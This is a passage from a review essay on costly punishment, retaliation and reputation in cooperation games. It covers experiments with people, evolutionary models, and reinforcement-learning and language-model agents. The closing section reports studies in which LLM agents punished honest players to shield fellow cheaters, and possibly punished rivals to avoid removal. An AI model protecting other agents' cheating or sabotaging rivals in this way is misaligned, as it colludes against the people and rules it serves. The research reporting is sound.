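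These differences explain much of the disagreement between the experiments. The version of Kamei and Putterman's game that most resembles Nikiforakis's also produced low contributions, so the higher contributions in their other versions cannot come only from a more forgiving group of students. The students in Rennes saw all the fines but contributed less than players with a single punishment stage. However, their labels changed every round, so nobody could build up a record, and one version had five punishment stages for every contribution, while Kamei and Putterman never allowed more than two. The Rennes experiment also used percentage fines and a different population, and no study has varied all of these features one at a time.

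Which results apply to a conflict outside these games depends on whether the people in it keep working together between acts of retaliation. Colleagues who snub one another usually have to, as in Kamei and Putterman's game, but neighbours who have stopped cooperating altogether have nothing to interrupt their feud.

### Whether punishment evolves when targets can retaliate

Researchers use evolutionary models to study whether the habits that participants brought to these experiments could have spread. Most of these models have assumed that the targets of punishment cannot retaliate. Raihani and Bshary cite a 2008 model by Marco Janssen and Clint Bushman among those in which punishment typically fails to support cooperation once modellers drop such restrictions. Engelmann and Nikiforakis, who tested a wide range of punishment strategies over 30 rounds, also cite the model as a reason to expect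 little gain from punishment even in the long run.

Retaliation is a serious obstacle because it widens the gap between punishers and second-order free riders. In the four-player game, if Dan retaliates with two points, Ann ends up 10 tokens behind Ben instead of 4. A metanorm would need correspondingly higher fines for non-punishers to offset the larger gap.

Retaliation can itself be an evolutionary disadvantage. Dan and another defector each lose 12 tokens to Ann's fines, but the other defector accepts his, while Dan spends another 2 tokens to hit back. If Ann cannot tell them apart and fines both again, Dan stays behind, and others copy the more submissive defector. If Dan's retaliation makes Ann less willing to punish anyone, the submissive defector also benefits, without spending any tokens on retaliation. Dan gains from retaliating only if Ann recognises him and spares him in later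 rounds, or if he competes so directly with her that her losses are his gains.

A cycle could explain why retaliation evolved in Wolff's model without making punishment useless, though this mechanism is a conjecture. Retaliators make punishers rare. Once hardly anyone punishes, being ready to retaliate no longer affects anyone's payoff, so it can drift to a low level, as vengefulness does in Axelrod's game when nobody defects. New punishers could then spread for a while, until retaliators become common again.

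Hiding punishers' identities can protect them from retaliation. Fehl and colleagues describe theoretical work on people who meet only once. In that work, a single stage of retaliation is enough to prevent stable cooperation, and concealing the punisher's identity makes cooperation more likely. Fehr and Gächter's players had this anonymity. But anonymity protects Carla when she fines a cooperator just as well as it protects Ann when she fines Dan, and it removes the information that helped Kamei and Putterman's players retaliate against the right people. Anonymity is therefore likely to work best in groups where few people punish cooperators, and openness where most people agree on who deserves punishment.

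## How reciprocity treats those who help defectors

Ann can respond to Dan's defection by no longer cooperating with him instead of fining him. This saves her the cost of cooperating, whereas she would have to pay a fee to fine him. Under direct reciprocity, players respond to how someone treated them. Under indirect reciprocity, they also respond to how someone treated others, so they can refuse to help Carla because she helped Dan.

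### One mistake between two players

The best-known form of direct reciprocity is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Suppose Ann and Dan play a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3, while defecting raises the player's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other's by 1. Each gets 2 per round if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator loses 2.

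Ann and Dan both intend to cooperate, but Dan defects by mistake in round two. The table shows Ann's move and then Dan's, with C for cooperation and D for defection.

| Round | Strict tit-for-tat | Generous tit-for-tat | Contrite tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| 2 | C, D (mistake) | C, D (mistake) | C, D (mistake) |
| 3 | D, C | C, C | D, C |
| 4 | C, D | C, C | C, C |
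| 5 | D, C | C, C | C, C |

Under strict tit-for-tat, each defection provokes exactly one more, so *m* in the formula for retaliation chains is 1. The two players take turns defecting until the game ends or another mistake interrupts them, and their average earnings fall from 2 to 1 per round.

A generous player forgives some defections at random. In the table, Ann happens to forgive Dan at once. If both players forgive a third of the time, *m* is two thirds and a single mistake leads to three defections on average, including the mistake itself. But a generous player is easier to exploit. If Dan always defects, he earns 4 whenever Ann forgives him and 0 otherwise. In a long game, he therefore earns more by always defecting than by cooperating if Ann forgives more than half of his defections.

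Contrite players track each other's standing. A player who defects against someone in good standing loses their own good standing until they next cooperate, but defecting against someone in bad standing is justified. A contrite player defects only when they are in good standing and the other player is not. Dan therefore accepts Ann's defection in round three and cooperates, which restores his standing. The non-contributors in Fehl and colleagues' experiment who did not retaliate when a contributor fined them behaved in much the same way.

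Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *The logic of contrition*, found that contrite tit-for-tat is as good as strict tit-for-tat at invading a population of defectors, and much better at recovering from mistaken moves when both players use it. But it is vulnerable to mistakes in perception. Suppose Dan cooperates but Ann thinks he defected. She defects, thinking this is justified. Dan sees her defection as unprovoked and defects in response, which Ann takes for a new offence. They then take turns defecting, just as strict players do.

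Whether generosity or contrition works better depends on the other players. According to *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, generosity is highly effective against players who have not adapted to mistakes, while contrition restores cooperation even faster among players who have. In experiments with people, reported in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar found that accidental errors reduced cooperation with a strict tit-for-tat partner, and that a more generous partner could overcome this effect.

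### Withdrawal in larger groups

In the four-player public goods game, Ann cannot withhold her contribution from Dan alone. If she keeps her 20 tokens after he defects, she gains 12 and he loses 8, but Ben and Carla, who contributed, also lose 8 each. They may not know whether she meant to punish Dan or simply wanted the money. If they respond by keeping their tokens too, everyone ends up with 20. A fine would have taken tokens only from Dan. For this reason, Roberts goes further than Fehl and colleagues and argues that punishment is useful only in groups of more than two.

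### Whether the highest earners punish

In *Winners don't punish* (2008), Dreber, Rand and colleagues tested what happens when paired players can either withdraw cooperation or pay to punish. Their 104 participants, from colleges and universities around Boston, played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with changing partners. After each round, the game had a 75 percent chance of continuing. Cooperating cost a player 1 unit and gave the other player 2 or 3, depending on the version. Defecting earned a player 1 unit and cost the other player 1.

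Instead of cooperating or defecting in a round, some participants could punish by paying 1 unit to make the other player lose 4. Compared with defecting, punishing left the punisher 2 units worse off and the other player 3 units worse off.

| Benefit of cooperation to the other player | Cooperation without punishment | Cooperation with punishment | Punishment as a share of all moves |
|---|---|---|---|
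| 2 | 21.2% | 52.4% | 7.6% |
| 3 | 43.0% | 59.7% | 5.8% |

Punishment made cooperation more common but did not significantly change average earnings. Among participants who could punish, those who punished most often tended to earn the least. In the version with the smaller benefit, none of the five highest earners ever punished.

The high earners might have met few defectors by luck, so Dreber and colleagues looked at what each participant did immediately after a partner defected. High earners tended to defect in return, as in tit-for-tat, while low earners were more likely to punish. In one game, a player punished a defection and the partner soon punished back. After six rounds, one had lost 20 units and the other 14, whereas six rounds of cooperation would have earned each player 6.

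Roberts objects that the design favours this result. A player who punishes cannot cooperate in that round, and tit-for-tat can already sustain full cooperation between two players, so punishment can add little. He is right that the experiment shows little about larger groups. But without punishment, participants cooperated in fewer than half of their decisions, far short of the full cooperation that tit-for-tat can achieve in theory.

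The games were also short. Participants played an average of 79 rounds with 24 different partners, so punishers had little time to benefit from a partner's better behaviour. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* found that, in a repeated group experiment, groups able to punish earned less at first, but their earnings then rose steadily. Earnings showed no such trend in groups without any sanctions.

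People who withdraw cooperation can lose earnings too. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) matched people with co-players whose strategy was designed to secure an excessive share of the gains from cooperation. Many participants accepted lower earnings by refusing to cooperate fully, which reduced the extortioner's earnings even more.

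### How observers judge help for a defector

If Carla has always cooperated with Ann, direct reciprocity gives Ann no reason to treat Carla differently for helping Dan. Ann does have a reason in models of indirect reciprocity. In these models, a donor chooses whether to give up some payoff to provide a recipient with a larger benefit, and observers then judge the donor. Donors in good standing are more likely to receive help later.

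The judgement follows an assessment rule. *Effect of memory, intolerance and second-order reputation on cooperation* (2020) compares four common rules. Under all four, a donor who helps a recipient in good standing receives good standing, and one who refuses receives bad standing. The rules differ only when the recipient is in bad standing, as Dan is here.

| Assessment rule | Carla's standing if she helps Dan | Ann's standing if she refuses to help Dan | Effect on people who protect defectors |
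|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | They gain standing, and those who refuse lose it |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | They keep their standing |
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | They lose standing |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | They lose standing, but so do those who refuse |

Stern judging discourages people from helping defectors without requiring anyone to lower their own payoff to punish the helpers. Suppose helping lowers the donor's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 3. Carla helps Dan, a defector, and loses standing. Ben, the next donor she meets, refuses to help her, so she misses out on 3 while he saves 1. If he helped her, he would lose standing too. The same rule covers those who help defectors, those who help the helpers, and so on, much as one instruction covers every order of punishment in Fudenberg and Maskin's construction.

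Image scoring has nearly the opposite effect. Observers ignore Dan's past and see only that Ann refused to help someone, so she may lose help she needs later. This discourages people from withholding help from defectors, much as counter-punishment discourages them from fining defectors. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* notes that cooperation under image scoring is also unstable if donors sometimes fail to give help they intended to.

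Under simple standing, which *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (2016) describes as the most tolerant rule, Carla loses only the payoff she gives up by helping. Shunning penalises both Carla and Ann, because a donor who meets Dan falls into bad standing whatever she does. Others then lose their standing by meeting that donor.

Ohtsuki and Iwasa identified eight combinations of assessment rules and behaviour, known as the leading eight, that can keep cooperation stable when everyone agrees on each person's standing. They include simple standing and stern judging. Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues point out in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (2018) that all eight use the same rules to judge how someone treats people in good standing, but differ in how they judge the treatment of people in bad standing. Cooperation can therefore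 be stable whether or not observers condemn those who help defectors. In *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) have since characterised all the stable norms for populations that share their assessments, even when people make mistakes.

Condemning such help may still have an advantage. *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity* (2013) reports an earlier analysis in which players using stern judging were more likely to earn higher payoffs than those using the milder standing rule.

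It is less clear whether people judge as sternly. In the experiment reported in *Reputation based cooperation* (2016), many participants considered only whether someone had helped others in the past, while a substantial fraction also considered how the people involved had behaved before. Carla would therefore lose standing with some observers for helping Dan, but others would see only that she had been generous.

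### Withholding help from free riders

Withholding help could also solve the problem of who bears the burden of punishing defectors in a public goods game. *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem* (Panchanathan and Boyd, 2004) models groups whose members play such a game once and then help one another over many periods. In each period, one randomly chosen member needs help, and each of the others can give up *c* to give that member *b*.

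There are three strategies.

- Defectors neither contribute to the public good nor help anyone.
- Cooperators contribute and try to help everyone.
- Shunners contribute but help only members in good standing.

Anyone who fails to contribute is in bad standing for life. A contributor who fails to help someone in good standing also loses standing, but can regain it by helping in a later period. Shunners can refuse to help a defector without losing standing, so despite their name, they do not use the shunning rule from the table above.

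Let *n* be the size of the group, *K* the net cost of contributing, *w* the chance of another period, and *e* the chance that a member who intends to help fails to do so. A few defectors cannot spread among Shunners if

((*n* − 1)/*n*) × ((1 − *e*)/(1 − *w*)) × (*b* − *c*) × (1 − *w* × *e*) > *K*.

The left side is the gain a member in good standing can expect from exchanging help. In one of Panchanathan and Boyd's examples, a group has 100 members, helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 2, there is a 95 percent chance of another period, and 5 percent of attempts to help fail. A member in good standing then gains about 17.9 over an average of 20 periods. Contributing lowers a member's payoff by 5, so defecting to avoid that loss leaves the member worse off.

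Cooperators are the second-order free riders in most models of punishment, but in this one they earn less than Shunners. When a member loses standing by failing to help, Shunners save *c* by refusing to help that member, while Cooperators still help and lose *c*. With the figures above, a lone Cooperator among Shunners loses about 0.9 units this way over an average game. Mistakes therefore make withholding help more profitable, but they make costly punishment less profitable because punishers have more people to fine. When Shunners withhold help, the group loses the gains from that exchange.

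A Cooperator who helps someone in bad standing gives up *c* but does not lose standing. Losing *c* is enough to make indiscriminate kindness unprofitable, but a friend or relative with another reason to help Dan loses nothing more. Under stern judging, the helper would also lose help from others.

The defectors in the model also never help one another. Suppose instead that they form an alliance and help only its members. If they make up a share *s* of the group, each gains about 17.9 × *s* from this help. Each Shunner gains about 17.9 × (1 − *s*), less the contribution of 5. The allied defectors do better than Shunners if they make up more than about 36 percent of the group. Panchanathan and Boyd did not study such alliances, but the example shows how defectors could weaken exclusion by replacing the group's help with their own.

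### Limits of the argument

The size of the public benefit does not appear in the condition above. Shunners can therefore enforce a contribution that does the group more harm than good, as long as each member loses less by contributing than by being excluded. Boyd and Richerson's argument about costly punishment has the same weakness.

The model also does not explain how people came to link the public good to mutual help. Panchanathan and Boyd consider a population of Reciprocators, who help one another but do not care whether anyone contributes to the public good. If a few Shunners refused to help these non-contributors, Reciprocators would see no reason for the refusal and stop helping the Shunners. In a long game, Shunners can invade this population only if people with the same strategy meet far more often than by chance, about as often as close relatives would. Shunners need only a small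 tendency to meet one another to invade a population of defectors, but mutual help without the link to the public good probably evolved first.

Fowler (2005), in *Second-order free-riding problem solved?*, objects that Panchanathan and Boyd's model leaves out people who contribute to the public good but then refuse to help others. In his simplified version of the model, cooperation breaks down once such people appear. Under their full rules, a person who did this would quickly lose standing, and Shunners would stop helping them. How strong the objection is therefore seems to depend on how closely members track one another's behaviour after the public goods game.

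Tracking who deserves help takes time and effort, which members can try to avoid. Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2016), in *Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment*, cite a study in which people who did not contribute to monitoring easily destabilised cooperation. This is another form of second-order free riding, in which people rely on others to do the tracking. Sasaki and colleagues propose that anyone who does not contribute to assessments should receive a bad image and be refused help. This rule works in their model across a broad range of conditions. It closely resembles a metanorm, except that members enforce it by withholding help.

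### When observers disagree

Panchanathan and Boyd assume that everyone knows how everyone else has behaved, and leave out errors of perception because these make the mathematics intractable. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* compares public assessment to a central authority that assigns each person a reputation that everyone else accepts. In most groups, people form opinions separately and sometimes make mistakes.

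Suppose everyone uses stern judging and Carla is in good standing, but Ben misreads something she did and thinks she is in bad standing. Ben refuses to help her, and Ann helps her. Because of Ben's one mistake, Ann now thinks badly of him for refusing to help a good person, and he thinks badly of her for helping a bad one. Others who see how Ann and Ben treat each other may take different sides.

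Hilbe and colleagues simulated such disagreements for each of the leading eight. In one set of simulations, a third of the players followed one of these strategies, a third always cooperated and a third always defected. Players saw 90 percent of interactions between others and misread 5 percent of what they saw. Players using stern judging eventually assigned good and bad standing at random, so they no longer judged players who helped defectors differently from anyone else.

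Players using stern judging considered unconditional defectors good half the time, and those using simple standing did so 31 percent of the time. Defectors refuse to help everyone, including one another, and both rules treat refusing a defector as acceptable. The more defectors there are, the more easily they can gain a good reputation this way.

Hilbe and colleagues then let players imitate those who earned more. With help worth five times its cost, unconditional defectors made up more than 99 percent of the population over the long run when the alternative was simple standing or stern judging. Consistent standing, another of the eight, made up 89 percent. Even so, the average rate of cooperation rarely exceeded 65 percent, and strategies only slightly different from consistent standing could sometimes invade.

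Under consistent standing, the effect of helping Dan depends on the helper's own standing. Carla loses her good standing if she helps him, but if she is already in bad standing, she regains good standing by helping him, whereas stern judging would require her to refuse. Because consistent standing is the most successful of the eight under noise and also condemns cooperators who help defectors, stern judging is unlikely to fail merely because it condemns those who help defectors.

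The simulations may overstate the problem, because players never discuss what they have seen. Hilbe and colleagues suggest that gossip could restore agreement. People can also rate each other on a finer scale than "good" or "bad". Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, found that finer scores can help, presumably because one misunderstanding then no longer ruins a reputation.

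### Punishment, metanorms and reciprocity compared

The table compares these ways of responding to defectors and to people who tolerate or help them.

| Mechanism | Cost to the person who uses it | Targeting | Information needed | Risk of chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly punishment | A fee for each punishment | One player, even in a large group | Who defected | High if targets can identify and fine their punishers |
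| Metanorm | Further fees for fining people who did not punish | One player who let a defection pass | Who defected, who knew about it and who punished | Each extra fine may provoke another |
| Direct reciprocity | No fee, but possibly the loss of future cooperation | One partner in a pair, but everyone in a public goods game | What the other player did | One mistake can cause endless alternation unless players are generous or contrite |
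| Indirect reciprocity | No fee, and the donor saves the cost of helping | One recipient at a time | The recipient's standing, on which observers must largely agree | Refusals can spread when observers disagree |

Metanorms and stern judging both respond to how people treat defectors. A metanorm penalises Ben for failing to fine Dan, whereas stern judging penalises Carla for helping Dan and requires only that Ben refuse to help Dan. Since refusing saves Ben money, he needs less pressure to comply with stern judging.

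The effect of withholding help also depends on how much Dan needs it and how many people refuse him. In Panchanathan and Boyd's group of 100, Dan could receive help from 99 others, so he loses about 1 percent of it if Ann alone refuses. A fine from Ann takes the same amount from him whether or not anyone else fines him. Groups whose members rarely need one another, or cannot agree on who has behaved badly, may therefore still have to rely on fines, despite the fees and the risk of retaliation.

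## Artificial agents in games with punishment

Computer scientists have artificial agents play many of the same games that students play in laboratories, sometimes with the option to punish. They mostly study whether punishment makes the agents cooperate. Few studies let one agent respond to another's punishment, so most results concern first-order punishment. The main exception is a small 2024 experiment in which agents that had cheated punished others for punishing a cheater.

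The agents are either reinforcement learners or language models. A reinforcement learner starts by acting almost at random and gradually learns to repeat actions that raised its reward, so its habits come from the game itself. A language model reads a description of the game and answers with a move. Its choice depends on habits from its earlier training on large amounts of text, and also on the wording of the prompt.

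### Learning to punish

*Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) compared two kinds of punishment among reinforcement learning agents. In direct punishment, an agent punishes its own partner. In third-party punishment, it punishes an agent for its behavior in an interaction with someone else. Third-party punishment led to more cooperation than direct punishment, and the two together led to the most. But populations that used direct punishment earned significantly more. Cooperation and earnings also did not rise together among the students in Fehr and Gächter's experiment.

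Direct punishment worked better when agents could also choose their partners by reputation. Dasgupta and Musolesi point out that partner choice can also give agents a reason to punish cooperators, since an agent that weakens its rivals becomes a more attractive partner. Many earlier studies had ruled this out by letting agents punish only defectors.

Adding a punishment action to a game often achieves little on its own, because an agent that punishes loses reward immediately, while any benefit comes later and depends on the target learning to behave differently. Some researchers have therefore given agents an extra reward for punishing, but this can backfire. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, tested one such method in a game where two agents collect coins. Both agents ended up punishing every action and never learned to collect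 coins.

### A rule for when and how much to punish

Tang and colleagues instead use a rule, Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation, to determine whether an agent punishes and how severely. Each agent first trains a separate network to predict which actions by another agent would most reduce its own reward. The network gives each possible action a probability, which is higher for more harmful actions. An action counts as a defection if its probability is higher than one divided by the number of possible actions, so the threshold is one half when there are two.

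The punishment depends on how harmful the action is. The most harmful action receives the full fine, and other defections receive a share of it equal to their probability divided by the highest probability. In one version of the public goods game, an agent that contributed nothing received the full fine, agents that contributed 0.1 and 0.2 received 79 and 70 percent of it, and full contributors were not fined.

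The chance of punishment depends on whether earlier punishments worked. The agent divides the game into periods of equal length and tracks how often the other agent defects in each. It then sets

chance of punishing = 1 − (earlier periods in which punishment failed) / (all earlier periods).

Roughly speaking, punishment fails in a period if defection is still common and has not declined. If punishment failed in four of ten periods, the agent punishes the next defection with 60 percent probability.

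Tang and colleagues work out how large the fine must be to deter defection in a public goods game with five agents. Each has 1 unit, and the pot is tripled before the agents share it. A contributor gets back 0.6 of its own unit, so contributing costs 0.4. If the other four agents each fine a defector by *f*, an agent does better by contributing when 4 × *f* > 0.4, so *f* must be above 0.1. In the simulations, agents cooperated fully once the fine reached 0.3, even when the fee was as high as 1.4.

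These agents will pay 1.4 to take 0.3 from someone else, which no sensible volunteer would do, because they learn only how to act in the underlying game. An agent's expected spending on punishment is the same whether it contributes or defects, so that spending doesn't affect which action it learns to choose. No agent can learn that it would save money by leaving the punishment to others. The method therefore excludes second-order free riders by design, much as Axelrod did by using one number for both kinds of punishment. It also excludes revenge, because the network that identifies defections uses only rewards from the underlying game, not fines.

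Replacing the trained network with an untrained one cut the group's reward from 24.6 to 0.01 in the coin game and from 439 to 61 in a foraging game. Adjusting the chance of punishment mattered much less. When all agents used the method, punishing every defection gave almost the same rewards, because the agents soon stopped defecting.

The adjustment did help against agents programmed to defect regardless of punishment, since the punisher eventually stopped wasting its own reward on punishing them. But this means a defector can escape punishment by ignoring it for long enough. The learning opponents in Tang and colleagues' tests moved towards cooperation instead, so they apparently did not discover this strategy.

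### Language models that prefer rewards

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models would pay to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of the same model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined one of two institutions, only one of which allowed sanctions. It then decided how much of its 20 tokens to contribute to that institution's pot, which the program multiplied by 1.6.

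Members of the sanctioning institution had 20 more tokens to spend on punishing or rewarding one another. Each token spent on punishment took 3 tokens from the target, and each token spent on a reward gave the target 1. The prompts gave the agents the rules but no goal. The table compares the models with people in a similar experiment by Gürerk and colleagues. The models labelled "reasoning" work through a problem at length before they answer.

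| Players | Average contribution | Share choosing the sanctioning institution | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high setting (reasoning) | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium setting (reasoning) | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
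| o3-mini, low setting (reasoning) | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

Every model used rewards more than punishment, while people did the opposite. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues wonder whether the models understand deterrence or merely prefer friendly interactions. The figures for o1-preview and o3-mini on its high setting come from a single run each, while the other models were each run five times.

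A model can have a low ratio of punishments to rewards and still punish fairly often. Llama's agents contributed an average of 18.7 tokens each. If nobody had punished, each would have earned 40 + 0.6 × 18.7, or about 51.2 tokens per round, but they earned 46.8. Rewards only move tokens from one agent to another, so they cannot explain the difference of 4.4 tokens. Each token spent on punishment removes 4 tokens from the group, which suggests that each agent spent about one token per round on punishment and many more on rewards.

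The experiment could not show much about revenge because the program gave every agent a new label in each round. The agents saw one another's sanctions, but an agent that had lost tokens could not find the one responsible.

### Models that punish high contributors

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of freely available language models, on the public goods game that Herrmann and colleagues had run in 16 cities. The game used the usual fee of 1 and fine of 3. The table gives model sizes in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

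| Model size | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Extra punishment for each token contributed | Correlation between punishment received and punishment given next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 | −0.13 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
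| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 | 0.04 |

The option to punish lowered final contributions at every model size, whereas it raised them by about 12 tokens in the human experiments that Teo uses for comparison. At three of the sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment, but the largest model mostly punished low contributors. This pattern does not follow model size in any simple way, and it changed considerably when Teo replaced the word "punishment" with "deduction", "fee" or "points". He therefore treats it as something for others to replicate.

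He takes the correlations in the last column as evidence that the models did not retaliate. In his view, they punished the most conspicuous contributor by reflex, before being provoked. The first-round results support this for the models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, which punished high contributors from the start. But the 7-billion-parameter model punished low contributors in the first round, so its later tendency to punish high contributors needs another explanation.

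The prompts may explain the lack of retaliation. The agents were told that nobody would know who had punished them, so they could at most take blind revenge. The published prompt for the punishment decision also lists only the current round's contributions, not earlier fines. If the models saw nothing else, they did not know that anyone had fined them, and a correlation near zero is weak evidence of how they would respond to a fine.

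The program also recorded a punishment of zero whenever it could not read a model's answer. Teo acknowledges that the models may have punished more than he reported, but thinks this hardly affects the correlations. That seems optimistic, since zeros scattered at random would weaken a correlation too.

Teo also tested whether the models planned ahead. The 32-billion-parameter model contributed more when the game had no fixed end, but at nearly every setting it kept contributing even when the prompt announced the final round. An agent that does not adjust to the end of a game may not punish strategically either, because deterrence depends on how many rounds remain. This may not apply to larger models, as Teo cites a benchmark in which some defected in the last round.

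### Groups that wrote their own rules

Agents can also decide together whether to require punishment. Niranjani, Kumar and Phan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, had six copies of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b play three games. In the public goods game, each agent received 10 tokens per round for 40 rounds, and the program multiplied the pot by 1.5. An agent could spend up to 3 tokens per round on punishment, and each token spent took 3 tokens from the target. Every ten rounds, the program removed the poorest player.

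Some groups started without rules and voted on new ones every ten rounds. Others received rules from an automated search, which had tried many sets of rules in simulated games and kept those that scored well. A third set of groups had no rules.

Of the 30 groups that voted, 29 adopted penalties for an authority to impose, such as a 5 percent deduction for anyone who contributed too little. None adopted a rule under which agents would pay to punish one another. The simulation had no authority to collect the penalties, so the rules depended on agents choosing to obey them. By contrast, the search produced a rule under which each agent was to spend one token on punishing a player who had contributed less than 10.

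Nearly all the self-governing groups in Niranjani and colleagues' study voted for sanctions, although the paper concludes that such groups are reluctant to impose sanctions on their own members. The groups avoided making any member pay the fee, so their rules resemble a punishment pool to which nobody has contributed.

The figure of 30 also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because only the public goods game had a punishment action. In the second game, agents could attack or steal from one another, and in the third they could only trade and talk. The result for punishment in the usual sense therefore comes from ten groups. Niranjani and colleagues describe it as a count of proposals, but it covers the rules that groups adopted, so an agent may have proposed punishment and lost the vote.

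Groups that used the rules from the search did best in the public goods game, but punishment may have had little to do with it. The rules included one on punishment and another that required every agent to contribute all 10 tokens. If everyone had obeyed and nobody had punished, the groups would have scored 0.75 on the study's measure of productivity, which counts the lost earnings of players whom the program removed. They averaged 0.744, so they must have contributed nearly everything and punished very little. The threat of punishment may have helped, or the agents may have just followed the instruction to contribute. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to rerun the game without the rule on punishment.

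It is unclear how often the groups without rules punished. Niranjani and colleagues report a conflict score of zero for every public goods run, and their appendix defines this score as the share of tokens spent on punishment. But the agents' earnings suggest that some did punish. In one set of runs, the program multiplied the pot by 1, so contributions did not change the group's total, and punishment was the only listed action that could reduce it. Groups without rules still earned about 13 percent less than groups with the rules from the search. Punishment is the obvious explanation, though some tokens may have disappeared for another reason, such as agents missing their turns.

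If these agents punished one another, they may have been trying to avoid removal rather than to enforce cooperation. An agent close to last place could stay in the game by paying 1 token to take 3 from a rival.

The rules from the search also worked badly in new conditions. When Niranjani and colleagues cut the multiplier to 0.75, every contributed token lost a quarter of its value. Groups under these rules kept contributing and did worse than groups with their own rules or no rules. Boyd and Richerson had argued that punishment can stabilise harmful rules, but the agents could also have kept contributing because they obeyed the prompt, without fearing a fine.

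### Alternatives to punishment

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to make language models cooperate without costly punishment. They tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, in four social dilemmas, and prompted each agent to maximise its own points. In the table, a score of 0 means agents earned what they would if everyone defected, and 1 means they earned what they would if everyone cooperated fully.

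| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| One round with no further help | 0.07 |
| New partners, with records of a partner's past rounds and those of its former partners | 0.23 |
| New partners, with a record of the partner's own past rounds | 0.32 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 |
| A mediator that can choose moves for the agents | 0.70 |
| A contract that sets payments for particular moves | 0.80 |

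The most effective mechanism was a contract, in which agents agree in advance that, for example, a defector must compensate the others. The compensation works like a fine, except that the other players receive the money and nobody has to pay a fee to impose it. Contracts therefore avoid second-order free riding, but they have to be enforced, which the program did automatically in these games.

Reputation worked much less well. In indirect reciprocity, observers need to know how a partner's former partners behaved to judge whether a refusal to help was justified. The fuller records included this information, but the models cooperated less with it than without it. They also cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. When a partner had defected in the previous round, the models defected between 80 and 100 percent of the time.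 These results give little reason to expect the models to distinguish a justified refusal from an ordinary defection.

The newer models nearly always defected when playing a single round, whether or not they used reasoning. This complicates Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' finding that reasoning models in particular struggled to cooperate. The two experiments used different instructions as well as different models, and an agent told to maximise its own points is following its instructions when it defects.

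Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that earned most. Average scores rose to at least 0.99 with repeated play, mediators and contracts. They could not run this simulation for reputation, where each agent's results depend on a changing set of partners.

### Cheaters who punished a punisher

Unlike these experiments, *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami, 2024) reports cases of a defector punishing someone for having punished another defector. It adapts Axelrod's norms game for seven agents, all run by a version of GPT-4 that is now several generations old.

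Each agent either took a test, which earned 50 points on average, or cheated, which earned about 30 more. The program then showed the agents the scores and who had cheated. In the discussion that followed, agents spoke in turn and could punish anyone by name. An agent who punished another lost 20 points, and the target lost 90.

Horiguchi and colleagues ran four sets of ten games in which they set the agents' vengefulness and boldness high or low. Agents high in both traits punished most often. In two of these agents' ten games, an honest agent punished a cheater, and another cheater then punished the honest agent. After reading the agents' messages, the researchers concluded that the cheaters who punished honest agents were protecting fellow cheaters to raise their own scores.

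The payoffs made such protection unusually attractive. In the public goods game, Carla loses money if Dan keeps defecting, but the payoffs that Horiguchi and colleagues list for cheating include no loss to other players, so a cheater would gain nothing if another cheater stopped. A cheater who feared being fined next could profit by paying 20 points if this reduced the chance of a 90-point fine by more than about 22 percentage points.

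In two other games, almost everyone cheated and agents punished those who had punished cheaters. According to Horiguchi and colleagues, the agents thought that punishing cheaters disrupted order when nearly everyone was cheating. This looks like the defector-protecting rule that Boyd and Richerson's argument allows, but two games are too few to show that the rule was stable.

Horiguchi and colleagues describe their results as metanorms and mention punishment for failing to punish cheaters. In their detailed examples, however, agents suffered for having punished. The experiment is therefore more evidence that language models can protect defectors than that they can develop Axelrod's metanorm.

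### How much the prompts supplied

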